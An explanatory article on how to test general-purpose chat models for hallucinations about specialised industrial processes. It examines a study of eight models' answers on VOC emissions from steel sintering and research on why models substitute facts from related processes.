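# Testing general-purpose chat models for false answers about specialised industrial processes

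## Chat models, hallucination and facts about industrial processes

General-purpose chat models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that answer typed questions on almost any subject in ordinary prose. An engineer can ask one what a particular furnace takes in, how hot it runs and what leaves the stack, and get a confident technical answer within seconds, whether or not the answer is right.

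Researchers call a chat model's statement a hallucination when it reads as fact but is false or is not supported by the material the model was given. Industrial processes are difficult for chat models because most have close relatives, such as a neighbouring unit in the same plant or a process with a similar name or overlapping chemistry, whose properties sound equally plausible. Su, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable Knowledge Graph Reasoning Enables LLM-Assisted Decision Support for Industrial VOCs*, reported such errors when they asked commercial chat models about emissions from one step of steelmaking. Among other errors, the models gave the characteristics of a different step.

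### How a chat model produces an answer

A chat model is built on a large language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment in a text. Software builds the answer by picking one of the likely candidates, adding it to the text and running the model again. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, and training sets those numbers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights when its predictions are wrong. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward the outputs that people prefer or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, the outputs that prove correct. Many recent models also write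 out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which helps most where a computer or a person can verify each step. It helps less with a fact such as the concentration of a gas in a factory's exhaust, which someone has to have measured.

A model that answers closed-book, meaning without documents or web search, relies only on its weights. These best capture patterns that recur across a lot of text, such as grammar, technical tone and the general shape of an engineering explanation. A given emission figure, however, may appear in only two or three papers. Fluent writing is therefore no evidence that the numbers in it are right.

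In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday as a day and month, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all in the requested format but wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that pre-training pushes a model towards some errors even when the training text contains none.

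Readers are poor at noticing when a model's answer is wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answer was to be correct, based on its accompanying explanation. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are long out of date, but the finding concerns readers more than models. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects they were judging, as does anyone asking about an unfamiliar process.

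Newer models recall more facts but still give wrong answers. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall across economically relevant fields, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 68 percent. The other 32 percent includes both wrong answers and questions the model declined to answer.

### False about the world, or unsupported by the documents

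The meaning of "hallucination" has changed with the technology. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. With chat models, the emphasis moved to false statements.

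Both senses of "hallucination" are still in use, and they need different checks. If a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the answer is factually false, because Jon Fosse won it. A summary can instead contradict its source, for example by stating that a company beat its revenue forecast when the article reported that it missed. An evaluator can establish that contradiction without knowing anything about the company.

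An answer can be true but unfaithful to the text the model was given. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, the correct year. Similarly, a model might report the textbook operating temperature for an industrial process when the plant's own manual specifies an unusual one.

Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, produced this failure deliberately. They reversed the steps in descriptions of four business processes, such as handling a sales order, and asked ten models to turn each description into a formal diagram. For the reversed sales order, Gemini 2.5 Pro's diagram was much closer to the customary sequence (a similarity of 0.44, where 1 is a full match) than to the sequence in the text (0.08). OpenAI's o4-mini, given the same text,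 matched it fully. Handling orders is very different from running a furnace, but a model might similarly substitute standard practice when given a description of a plant that departs from it.

Liu and colleagues argue that before anyone can label a statement a hallucination, they must decide what counts as true, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. This is good practical advice for evaluators, who need to decide before scoring whether to follow the manual or the textbook. Their definition is stricter than the one used here in one respect, because they class a claim that the reference cannot settle as "unknown" rather than as a hallucination. When answers are supposed to come from supplied documents, it makes more sense to count such claims as hallucinations, because the user cannot check a figure that appears in none of the documents.

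The labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are best avoided because researchers use "extrinsic" in different senses. In work on summaries, an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that cannot be confirmed from the source but may well be true. Kalai and colleagues use the word for statements that contradict the training data or external reality.

### Process-level facts and three ways to get them wrong

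A process-level fact is a fact about one industrial process, such as its feed, temperature, emissions or usual faults, that may not hold for related processes. "This unit burns 50 kilograms of coke per tonne of product" is a process-level fact, while "Steelmaking uses a lot of energy" is too general to be one. Three errors with such facts matter most here. The examples below are illustrations from ordinary manufacturing, not actual model outputs.

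**Cross-process transfer** is an error in which a model attributes a property of one process to a related one. For example, a model asked how brazing joins two steel parts might answer that their edges melt and flow together. This happens in fusion welding, but in brazing only the filler metal melts.

An **invented cause** is an explanation that sounds plausible but does not apply to the process asked about. One example is the answer that a powder-coated panel has a dimpled surface because solvent evaporated too quickly. Powder coating uses no solvent, and a more likely cause is a film of the wrong thickness or an oven that heats the part too slowly. The solvent explanation comes from wet painting, so this answer is also a cross-process transfer. Such overlaps are common enough that a scorer needs a rule for them.

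A **generic summary** is mostly true but could describe many processes, and it omits what the question asked for. For example, when asked how to bring 6061 aluminium alloy to its hardened T6 condition, a model replies that heat treatment involves heating, holding and cooling, that the settings depend on the alloy, and that good temperature control is essential. The user wanted specific steps, such as holding the alloy at about 530 °C, quenching it in water, then ageing it for around eight hours near 175 °C.

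There is nothing false in that answer about aluminium, so a count of false statements would give it full marks. The fault is omission, and catching it takes a second measurement. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, define the two quantities:

- factual precision = supported claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer
- factual recall = reference facts that the answer covers ÷ all reference facts

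The aluminium answer makes three correct claims but covers none of the three steps the user needed, so its precision is 3/3 and its recall is 0/3. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) argues that omitting key information can be as harmful as stating falsehoods, which seems plausible for a user who is setting an oven.

Measuring what answers omit, as well as what they get wrong, can change how models rank. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMUT, a test of 1,813 everyday questions about photographs. Each question has a checklist of about 15 points that a full answer might cover. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best overall score of the 14 models tested, missed 29.2 percent of the points and contradicted 4.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the smallest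 share, 2.6 percent, but came third overall because it missed 38.6 percent.

Some of those omissions are failures to recognise the object in the picture. Gemini's overall score rose from 58.7 to 73.7 percent when the questions named the object in words. None of the questions concern industrial plant. Omission does not always outweigh error. In one of the three sets of questions that Jafari and colleagues used, three of the six models had higher recall than precision, so an evaluator has to measure both omission and error.

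### Coking, sintering and electric-arc steelmaking

Most of the world's steel starts as iron ore in a blast furnace, a tall shaft in which hot gas removes oxygen from the ore. Coking and sintering prepare material for that furnace. Electric-arc steelmaking is a separate route that can operate without a blast furnace.

Coking turns coal into coke, a hard, porous fuel that is nearly pure carbon. Rows of narrow, sealed ovens heat the coal for most of a day. With no air inside, the coal cannot burn. It gives off gas and tarry vapours instead, and the coke remains.

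Sintering makes fine ore usable in a blast furnace, where loose powder would block the flow of gas. In the usual arrangement, described in the European Environment Agency's *Sinter and Pelletizing Plants* (2000), a moving grate up to 4 metres wide and 100 metres long carries a damp mixture of ore fines, additives such as limestone, and small particles of coke called coke breeze. Burners ignite the mixture at 1,100 to 1,200 °C. The coke then keeps burning without them, and air drawn down through the bed moves the flame front through it. The grains melt at their surfaces and stick together. Each tonne of sinter takes 38 to 55 kilograms of coke. The plant also recycles dusts and scale from elsewhere in the steelworks, which can add chlorine and oil. The ore and coke also contain some chlorine.

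An electric-arc furnace melts scrap mainly with the heat of an arc between graphite electrodes and the metal. Some furnaces also take iron made directly from ore, but scrap is the usual charge, and it can arrive with paint, oil and plastic still on it.

| Process | Main feed | Temperature | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coking | Coal, heated without air | About 1,000–1,100 °C | Coke, with gas and tar as by-products |
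| Sintering | Iron-ore fines, coke breeze, limestone | 1,300–1,480 °C in the burning bed | Porous lumps of sinter for the blast furnace |
| Electric-arc steelmaking | Mostly steel scrap | About 1,600 °C in the molten steel | Liquid steel |

Coking and sintering are easy to confuse. Coking produces coke, sintering burns it as fuel, and the two units often stand on the same site. "Sintering" also refers to a different process, in which manufacturers of metal or ceramic parts heat pressed powder until it bonds.

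All three processes release volatile organic compounds (VOCs), which are carbon-based chemicals that evaporate readily at ordinary temperatures. Many of them react with nitrogen oxides in sunlight to form ozone near the ground, and some are toxic. Legal definitions of VOCs differ. European Union law on industrial emissions sets a minimum vapour pressure of 0.01 kilopascals at 20 °C, whereas United States air-quality rules exclude a list of compounds that contribute little to ozone, such as acetone. A question about "total VOCs" therefore has no single right answer unless it specifies a definition.

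Benzene, toluene, ethylbenzene and xylene are VOCs that occur together so often that chemists call them BTEX, after their initials. Benzene, which causes leukaemia, is a ring of six carbon atoms, and the other three are the same ring with small carbon groups attached. Coke-oven vapour is a classic source of BTEX, but sinter plants can also release some when they burn coke and oily residues. Because the presence of benzene doesn't distinguish the two, a good test question asks which compounds dominate and in what amounts. Sinter plants are a small source of VOCs overall. In the 1990 European inventory that the European Environment Agency cites, they accounted for 0.1 percent of non-methane VOC emissions and 4.9 percent of carbon monoxide emissions.

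### The evaluator's tasks

To test how far a chat model can be trusted on a specialised industrial process, an evaluator first writes the questions. The most revealing are paired questions, which ask the same thing about two related processes whose correct answers differ. The evaluator then writes an answer key with a source and a permitted range for every figure. The key should be finished before the evaluator reads any model's answers, because a fluent wrong answer can easily influence it. The models answer without consulting any sources (closed-book), and the evaluator scores false statements and omissions separately. Some useful questions will have no published answer and need other checks, such as tracing each claim to a source. These results provide a baseline for testing remedies. The evaluator can give the model relevant documents to answer from (retrieval grounding) or limit what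 it may answer (a domain constraint), then ask the same questions again and check whether false statements decrease and whether omissions increase.

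## What eight chat models said about steel sintering

Su and colleagues asked eight commercial chat models to name the "key characteristic" VOCs that sintering emits in the steel industry. They also asked Chat-ISV, a system they had built to answer from 382 research papers on steel-industry VOCs, and presented its answer as the accurate one.

The paper gives settings for only four of the eight models. Those four, listed in the supplement, are GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-chat, Qwen-Max and Gemini-pro. They received no worked examples and ran at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word, and a low value makes answers more alike from run to run. The results table adds GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4. Five models are criticised by name in the main text, and only Gemini-pro is on the supplement's list. The other four may well have had the same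 settings, but readers have to assume so.

Newer models have long since replaced most of the eight. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month later, and GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, is older than both. The most recent is Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026. Some of the names refer to more than one model. DeepSeek, for example, has used "DeepSeek-chat" for several successive versions. The answers can illustrate how a chat model goes wrong about sintering, but they are a poor guide to how often current models make such mistakes.

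### The eight answers

A few chemical families recur in the answers. Aromatics, which include BTEX, contain at least one benzene-type ring. Polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs), such as naphthalene, have two or more fused rings. Alkanes and alkenes contain only carbon and hydrogen, and alkenes have a carbon-carbon double bond. Oxygenated VOCs, such as acetone and formaldehyde, also contain oxygen. Halogenated VOCs contain chlorine, bromine or a similar element.

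Su and colleagues print a summary of each answer, not its full wording.

| Model | What the answer put first | Other compounds it listed | Authors' diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Aromatics and PAHs, especially BTEX | Formaldehyde, acetaldehyde, ethylene, propylene | None |
| GPT-4o | BTEX and PAHs | Formaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, sometimes traces of halogenated compounds | Benzene compounds carried over from coking |
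| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Six families, starting with PAHs and BTEX | Formaldehyde, chlorobenzenes, chlorophenols, furans, pyridine | Generic |
| Kimi K2.5 | Six families, starting with alkanes and alkenes | Benzene, chloromethane, dichloromethane, thiophene, acetonitrile | Generic |
| DeepSeek-chat | Aromatics, especially BTEX, with carbon disulfide as a marker | Isopentane, 1,2,4-trimethylbenzene, methyl bromide | None |
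| Qwen-Max | Benzene compounds as major targets for control | Alkanes, alkenes, halogenated compounds, PAHs, oxygenated VOCs | None |
| Gemini-pro | Oxygenated VOCs and aromatics | Acetone, formaldehyde, benzene, chloromethane | Wrong dominant compounds |
| GLM-4 | Four families, starting with chlorinated VOCs | Chlorobenzene, dichloromethane, vinyl chloride, phenol, benzene | Chlorine blamed on PVC in scrap steel |

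All eight models named benzene or other aromatics, as did Chat-ISV, which also listed alkanes, alkenes and halogenated hydrocarbons. Chat-ISV's answer differed most clearly in giving numbers. It put halogenated hydrocarbons at about 25 percent of emissions. It also gave emissions per tonne of sinter as 11.14 grams of non-methane hydrocarbons (compounds of only carbon and hydrogen, excluding methane) and 0.9973 grams of chloromethane.

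The paper reports three kinds of fault in the general models' answers. It describes the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Kimi K2.5 as coherent but generic, because both missed the unusually high levels of chlorinated compounds in sinter gas and gave no accurate emission factors (the mass of pollutant released per tonne of product). According to the paper, GPT-4o wrongly attributed coking's benzene compounds to sintering. The paper also reports more explicit errors about the process from GLM-4 and Gemini-pro. GLM-4 attributed the chlorine to PVC plastic in scrap steel, which is a source in electric-arc steelmaking, and Gemini-pro named the wrong dominant compounds.

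These verdicts are the authors' own reading of the answers. Their paper also reports 400 blind ratings by experts, but those cover only Chat-ISV.

### Benzene compounds in sinter gas

The diagnosis of GPT-4o is right only if benzene compounds are typical of coking and not of sintering. Coke ovens certainly emit them, but measurements differ on whether they are also the most abundant organic compounds in sinter gas.

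Li and colleagues (2019), in *The ignored emission of volatile organic compounds from iron ore sinter process*, burned sinter mix in a pot, a laboratory vessel that represents a small section of the moving grate, and simulated the heating in a separate experiment. In both experiments, the major VOCs were benzene, toluene, xylene and ethylbenzene, nearly the same list that GPT-4o gave. The greatest variety of compounds appeared at 500 °C, far below the temperature of the burning bed. This suggests that many of them escape from the fuel as it warms up, before the flame front reaches it.

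Tsai and colleagues (2008), in *Volatile organic compound constituents from an integrated iron and steel facility*, got a similar result from a working steelworks rather than a pot. Its sintering process emitted more than 9 grams each of six compounds per tonne of product: toluene, benzene, xylene, ethylbenzene, 1,2,4-trimethylbenzene and isopentane. All but isopentane are aromatics. Across the works, aromatics made up 45 to 70 percent of the VOC concentration. The sintering exhaust had a higher VOC concentration than the cokemaking exhaust, but in the workplace air, concentrations were highest at cokemaking because vapours leak from the ovens.

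Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) provide the best support for Su and colleagues in *Emission characteristics and reactivity of volatile organic compounds from typical high-energy-consuming industries*. They measured 102 VOCs from eight sources in North China, including a sinter plant and two points on a coke oven. Alkanes were the largest group in the sinter gas, at 45.9 percent, while aromatics were the largest at the top of the coke oven, at 52.9 percent. An evaluator who had only this paper would mark GPT-4o's answer wrong and could reasonably suspect that the answer came from information about coking.

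Even here, the contrast is less clear than it looks. The claim that "coking emits mainly aromatics" is true at one sampling point but false at the coke oven's chimney, where alkenes were the largest family at 49.1 percent. Benzene was also among the dominant individual compounds in all eight sources, including sintering.

The diagnosis that GPT-4o confused sintering with coking is therefore doubtful. Its answer agrees with Li and colleagues and with Tsai and colleagues, but disagrees with Wang, Wang and colleagues about which family comes first. A model that had learned only from papers about sintering could have given the same answer. GPT-4o-mini's answer was much the same, but the authors did not say that it had confused the two processes.

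Chat-ISV's own database, a knowledge graph extracted from the 382 papers, does not settle the matter in the authors' favour either. In the graph, sintering is linked more strongly with PAHs, while coking is linked more closely with alkanes, aromatics and alkenes. GPT-4o named PAHs as half of its core answer, so on that point its answer matches the graph better than the printed summary of Chat-ISV's answer, which does not mention PAHs.

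GPT-4o-mini listed benzo[a]pyrene, a PAH, as a VOC. This compound is a five-ringed solid that hardly evaporates at room temperature, and its vapour pressure is millions of times below the European Union's threshold for a VOC. Su and colleagues do not raise this problem, and their own classification also gives PAHs as an example of VOCs. An evaluator who adopted the European definition would have to mark down both the model's answer and that classification.

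Gemini-pro's claim that aromatics dominate has the same support as GPT-4o's. None of the three sets of measurements supports its other claim, that oxygenated VOCs dominate, although Wang, Wang and colleagues did find acetaldehyde, an oxygenated compound, prominent in every source. They found that oxygenated VOCs were the largest group, at 65.3 percent, in pelletizing, where a plant rolls fine ore into balls and fires them. Pelletizing is another way of preparing ore for the blast furnace, so the claim may come from mixing up the two processes, but the authors did not suggest this and a single answer cannot confirm it.

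DeepSeek-chat's answer, which the authors did not assess individually, may be the most interesting. It listed aromatics first and added isopentane, 1,2,4-trimethylbenzene and methyl bromide. Tsai and colleagues reported all of these, including high levels of methyl bromide (which they call bromomethane) in the sintering process. Like their paper, the answer stressed the compounds' contribution to ozone. Methyl bromide would be an odd guess from general chemistry, so the model's training data probably included the paper by Tsai and colleagues or later work that drew on it. Carbon disulfide, the answer's "distinctive marker", is not among the compounds that Tsai and colleagues single out, and may be wrong.

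Su and colleagues write in their supplement that general models tend to produce plausible but unreliable answers, for instance by fabricating the dominant pollutants. DeepSeek-chat is one of the models the supplement lists, but this criticism does not apply to most of its answer.

### How much a sinter plant emits

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Kimi K2.5 lost credit partly for giving no accurate emission factors, although the question had not asked for any. It asked which compounds are characteristic, which a model could answer correctly without numbers. The number that Chat-ISV supplied is also much less general than it looks.

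*Influence of raw material moisture and fuel on sintering flue gas* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figure, 11.14 grams of non-methane hydrocarbons per tonne of sinter. Chat-ISV very likely got the figure from this paper. Wang, Liu and colleagues obtained it in a sinter cup, a laboratory vessel like Li and colleagues' pot, with coke powder as the fuel. When they used coal instead, non-methane hydrocarbons nearly tripled to 32.55 grams per tonne, and total VOCs rose twentyfold, from 18.78 to 378.27 grams. Most of the VOCs came from volatile matter in the raw materials, and coal contains far more of it than coke does.

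A result of 11.14 grams is respectable for one fuel in one laboratory apparatus. But Su and colleagues describe what Chat-ISV retrieves as quantitative industrial evidence, and an engineer would naturally take the figure as typical of a working plant.

The measurements from a real steelworks are much higher. Each of the six compounds that Tsai and colleagues list for sintering exceeds 9 grams per tonne, and all six are non-methane hydrocarbons. Together they come to more than:

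6 × 9 = 54 grams per tonne

That is nearly five times Chat-ISV's figure for all non-methane hydrocarbons, even though it leaves out every other hydrocarbon in the gas. It also exceeds the 32.55 grams from the coal test.

Wang, Wang and colleagues' data point the other way, though comparing them takes a conversion. They report concentrations, in milligrams per cubic metre of gas, and an emission factor also depends on how much gas the plant blows out for each tonne of sinter:

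grams per tonne = milligrams per cubic metre × cubic metres per tonne ÷ 1,000

A United Nations guide to estimating dioxin releases, *Annex 16 Complementary information to source category 2a Iron Ore Sintering*, uses 2,000 cubic metres per tonne for ordinary plants. The highest average concentration at any of the eight sources was 7.08 milligrams per cubic metre. Even if that source was the sinter plant, its total VOCs at that volume would be only about 14 grams per tonne, which is reasonably close to Chat-ISV's figure and far below 54.

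Both figures are possible. Reported concentrations of non-methane VOCs in sinter gas range from under 1 to about 120 milligrams per cubic metre, which would be roughly 1 to 240 grams per tonne at the same gas flow.

Part of the spread comes from differences in the material being sintered. In *Effect of adding steel plant sludge into sintering process on flue gas*, researchers in China added sludge from a steelworks to the sinter mix, as some works do to avoid sending waste off site. With 5 percent sludge, VOC emissions per tonne of sinter rose by 1,577 percent, to almost 17 times the baseline, and sulphur dioxide rose by 143 percent. Two plants with accurate reporting but different recycling practices could easily differ by more than the published figures do. Wang, Wang and colleagues add that results also depend on how many compounds a study measures and how the plant cleans its gas.

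Chat-ISV's second number has a simpler problem. In the main text Su and colleagues give chloromethane as 0.9973 milligrams per cubic metre, a concentration. In the table of answers the same digits appear as 0.9973 grams per tonne, an emission factor. At 2,000 cubic metres per tonne, the concentration would be equivalent to:

0.9973 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 2.0 grams per tonne

The text and the table would agree only if the plant released 1,000 cubic metres of gas per tonne. The United Nations guide assumes 1,500 even for advanced plants with reduced gas flow. One of the units is almost certainly wrong. If the text is right, the table's figure is about half what it should be.

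The authors may have miscopied the unit when they summarised the answer, or Chat-ISV may have retrieved a passage with a concentration in it, kept the digits and changed the unit. The second error would be a hallucination from a system designed to prevent them. A wrong unit with the correct digits is also hard to spot, because a reader who searches the source for "0.9973" will find it.

Chat-ISV did not give the main emission factor consistently either. It had earned credit for including the figure, 11.14 grams, in an answer to a question that did not ask for it. In a sample from the separate expert evaluation, it was asked only for sintering's average emission factor for non-methane hydrocarbons, and it replied that its context did not give a complete one. Of the three experts whose scores the sample shows, two gave this answer 1 point out of 2 and one gave it 0.

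### Where the chlorine comes from

Su and colleagues have better support for treating chlorinated compounds as important in sinter gas. *Gaseous and Particulate Chlorine Emissions From Typical Iron and Steel Industry* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2020) measured chlorine from the main processes at Chinese steelworks. Sintering emitted unexpectedly high concentrations of chloromethane, dichloromethane and chloroethane. Ironmaking, steelmaking and the works' own coal-fired power plant emitted very little chlorine of any kind. The equipment that removes sulphur from sinter gas reduced the chlorinated hydrocarbons only slightly.

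Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Kimi K2.5 both listed chlorinated compounds, which a complete answer should include. Kimi K2.5 named chloromethane and dichloromethane, two of the compounds that Ding and colleagues found, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet named chlorobenzenes and chlorophenols. The printed summaries contain no statement that sintering emits unusually large amounts of these compounds.

Both answers can still fairly be called "generic". Each listed six chemical families without saying which matter most, and a similar list would suit many processes that burn fossil fuel. The authors' verdict is stronger than their stated reasons for it. In one, they ask for numbers that the question did not request, and in the other, they overlook compounds that the models named.

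GLM-4's alleged error is different because it concerns the source of the chlorine. PVC, a plastic that is more than half chlorine by weight, can enter an electric-arc furnace with dirty scrap. But a sinter plant's feed does not include scrap steel, so PVC from scrap cannot be the usual source of chlorinated compounds in the plant's exhaust.

The chlorine arrives with the ore, the coke and the recycled residues, and *De novo synthesis in iron ore sintering* (2016) describes it as always present in the feed. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Research Progress on Formation Mechanism and Control Technology of Dioxins*, review ways to keep chlorine out, because dioxins, a family of very toxic compounds, cannot form without it. Their recommendations include:

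- choosing ore and coal with little chlorine, or replacing the coal with coke powder
- using less calcium chloride as an additive
- limiting recycled dust and mill scale (the flakes of iron oxide that come off steel during rolling), or removing the oil from them first
- no longer rinsing mill scale with treated wastewater from the acid baths that clean steel

PVC does not appear among them, though some of its chlorine might reach the sinter mix indirectly. Experiments described by He and colleagues add washed ash from household-waste incinerators to the mix, and plastics supply part of the chlorine in such ash. A steelworks might also recycle dust from a furnace that had melted dirty scrap. Neither route would make "PVC in scrap steel" a good answer to a question about ordinary sintering.

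If GLM-4 gave this explanation, Su and colleagues' diagnosis is right, and the error is both an invented cause and a cross-process transfer, like the powder-coating example. But the printed summary of GLM-4's answer includes only "feedstock composition", oxygen, residence time and environmental effects, not PVC or scrap. Readers cannot confirm the most convincing error in the comparison from the printed evidence alone. The claim may be in the full answer, and Su and colleagues have put their question-and-answer records in a public repository.

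### What one question can show

If GLM-4 did blame PVC in scrap, that one answer is enough to show that a chat model could give sintering a cause from electric-arc steelmaking. But we can learn almost nothing from one question about how often such errors happen. When a model gets its only question wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval for its error rate on similar questions runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. Asking eight models the same question does not help much, because any flaw in the question affects every answer.

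This question is ambiguous, because "key characteristic" could mean the compounds that sintering emits in the largest amounts or the ones that distinguish it from other processes. Benzene is a good answer only on the first reading. Chloromethane, which Chat-ISV put forward, has a similar problem, because Wang, Wang and colleagues found it among the dominant compounds in all eight of their sources, from coke ovens to cement kilns. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that its high concentration may still distinguish a sinter plant from the rest of a steelworks, but its presence alone would not.

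The comparison also gave Chat-ISV a large advantage. Chat-ISV could look up answers in a library of papers on the subject, and the people who assembled the library also judged the answers. A better result from Chat-ISV might show that its knowledge graph works, or only that a model does better when it has relevant papers.

One question also can't show where a wrong answer came from. If GPT-4o had confused sintering with coking, it should give much the same list for both and a different one for, say, a cement kiln. If it gives BTEX and PAHs for all three, it is giving a stock answer about burning fuel rather than confusing sintering with coking in particular. Su and colleagues asked Chat-ISV about both sintering and coking to demonstrate how users can explore the graph, but they report no answers about coking from the eight general models.

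## Why a model gives the answer for a related process

Of the three errors, cross-process transfer has the best-tested explanation. The explanation for invented causes is partial, and the explanation for generic summaries is mostly conjecture. The experiments used random word fragments, famous people, films and made-up terms. None tested industrial plant, so applying their results to coking and sintering is an inference.

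### How a common fact displaces a rarer one

Suppose a model's training text contains many sentences like "In a steelworks, the coking plant heats its feed without air" and only a few like "In a steelworks, the sinter plant heats its feed in a stream of air". Before the answer ("without air" or "in a stream of air"), the two sentences differ only in the name of the plant.

The shared words precede "without air" far more often than "in a stream of air", so the model learns during training to predict "without air" from those words alone. When someone asks about the sinter plant, the shared words favour the coking answer and only the word "sinter" counts against it. If that word has too little influence, the model responds as though it were missing and gives a false answer, even though every sentence in the training text was true.

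Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, call this effect knowledge overshadowing. In one example, a model was asked to name a famous singer in North Korea and answered "Kim Jong Un", because "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer".

They measure the effect with two rates. The recall rate, RR, is how often the model gives the common answer when the question is about the common subject, where that answer is right. The hallucination rate, HR, is how often it gives the same answer when the question is about the rarer subject, where it is wrong. The relative hallucination rate is:

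R = HR ÷ RR

If a model answers "without air" to 90 of 100 questions about coking and to 27 of 100 about sintering, the ratio R is 0.27 ÷ 0.90, or 0.30. Dividing by the coking rate allows for models that are unreliable about coking too. An evaluator can calculate R from the answers to paired questions, without seeing any training text.

Relative popularity, P, does require the training text. If the text contains m statements of the common fact and n statements of the rarer one:

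P = m ÷ n

To control P exactly, Zhang and colleagues built training sets from random word fragments, in which nothing from ordinary language could help or mislead a model. They varied P from 2:1 to 100:1 and used models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). R rose in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of P:

R(P) = α log(P ÷ P<sub>c</sub>)

Here α and P<sub>c</sub> are constants fitted to the results. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of P adds the same amount to R, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 raises R as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1.

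They then trained existing models further on invented facts in plain English. In one set, five events had the answer "Dubai" and a sixth had "Istanbul", and models tended to answer "Dubai" for the sixth as well. The law fitted to the random fragments predicted the error rates on these English tasks with an average relative error of 8.0 percent.

The law also fits figures from the group's earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, in which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on invented events and their locations. The model's hallucination rate was 51.2 percent at 10:1, 59.4 at 25:1, 67.8 at 50:1 and 74.4 at 100:1. Plotted against log P, a straight line through the first and last points gives 60.4 and 67.4 for the middle two, within about a point of the measurements. On that line, each doubling of P adds 7 points. The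 rate has to level off eventually, and on random fragments the same model had already reached 100 percent at 100:1.

### How much more common is coking?

Su and colleagues' literature search found 169 papers on coking and 46 on sintering, which gives:

P ≈ 169 ÷ 46 ≈ 3.7

On the Llama-2-7B line, a ratio of 3.7 corresponds to an error rate of about 41 percent. This figure illustrates the formula and is not a forecast. The line gives 28 percent even at a ratio of 1:1, where neither fact is more common, so a large part of the 41 percent is unrelated to popularity. The line also comes from a small, old model that learned a few invented facts.

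The ratio is also unreliable. Chat models learn from textbooks, patents, company websites and forum posts as well as papers, and developers rarely publish the mix. A paper may state a fact once or thirty times, and many papers on steelworks cover both processes. "Sintering" can also mean the bonding of pressed powder, so the strongest competitor for a question about sintering may not be coking. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that they cannot measure P accurately in large bodies of natural text.

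The 2024 paper came closest with OLMo, a model whose training text is public. It compared counts of mentions in that text with the model's mistakes. When asked for famous homosexual marriages, OLMo included a heterosexual couple, and mentions of heterosexual marriages outnumbered mentions of homosexual ones by 3.8 to 1. OLMo also got a question containing "not" wrong at a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. A ratio of 3.7 is therefore not obviously too small to matter, but the paper gives only a handful of chosen examples and no count of how often OLMo answered correctly.

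A larger experiment is another reason to distrust totals like 169 and 46. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote short biographies that each fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact to each that ruled out one of them. They asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 which scientist each of 2,925 biographies described. If overall fame caused the errors, the models should have failed more often when the wrong scientist was more famous.

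The opposite happened in all eight combinations of model and thinking setting. GPT-5.2 at its high setting erred on 8.2 percent of questions when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5 percent when the wrong scientist was not. This is plausibly because models have more reliable facts about famous people, including facts that rule them out. Similarly, a model trained on plenty of text about coking might be better able to rule out coking when it is the wrong answer.

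Hu and colleagues conclude that how often a particular association appears in the training text, such as a person with a prize, matters more than how often the name appears. They could not count these associations, so this remains an interpretation. Applying it to coking and sintering would mean counting statements of a specific fact, such as which VOC is dominant, rather than papers about each process.

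### Do larger models make the error more often?

Zhang and colleagues report in both papers that larger models show more overshadowing. This seems to conflict with the better scores that newer, larger models get on industrial questions.

The evidence for an effect of model size is weaker than the claim. In the 2024 paper, the cleanest comparison uses five models from one family, Pythia, on random fragments. The average hallucination rate was 77.3 percent for the smallest model (160 million parameters), 82.1 percent for the largest (2.8 billion), and near 78 percent for the three in between. Larger gaps appear only between families, which differ in design and training text as well as size, and there the rate does not consistently rise with size. For example, on questions about event dates at 100:1, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J had a lower rate (45.9 percent) than the 2.8-billion-parameter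 Phi-2 (50.1 percent).

The result may also depend on when training stops. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, tracked overshadowing throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The overshadowing rate often climbed to nearly 100 percent early in training, then fell to zero. Larger models began to overshadow sooner but recovered faster.

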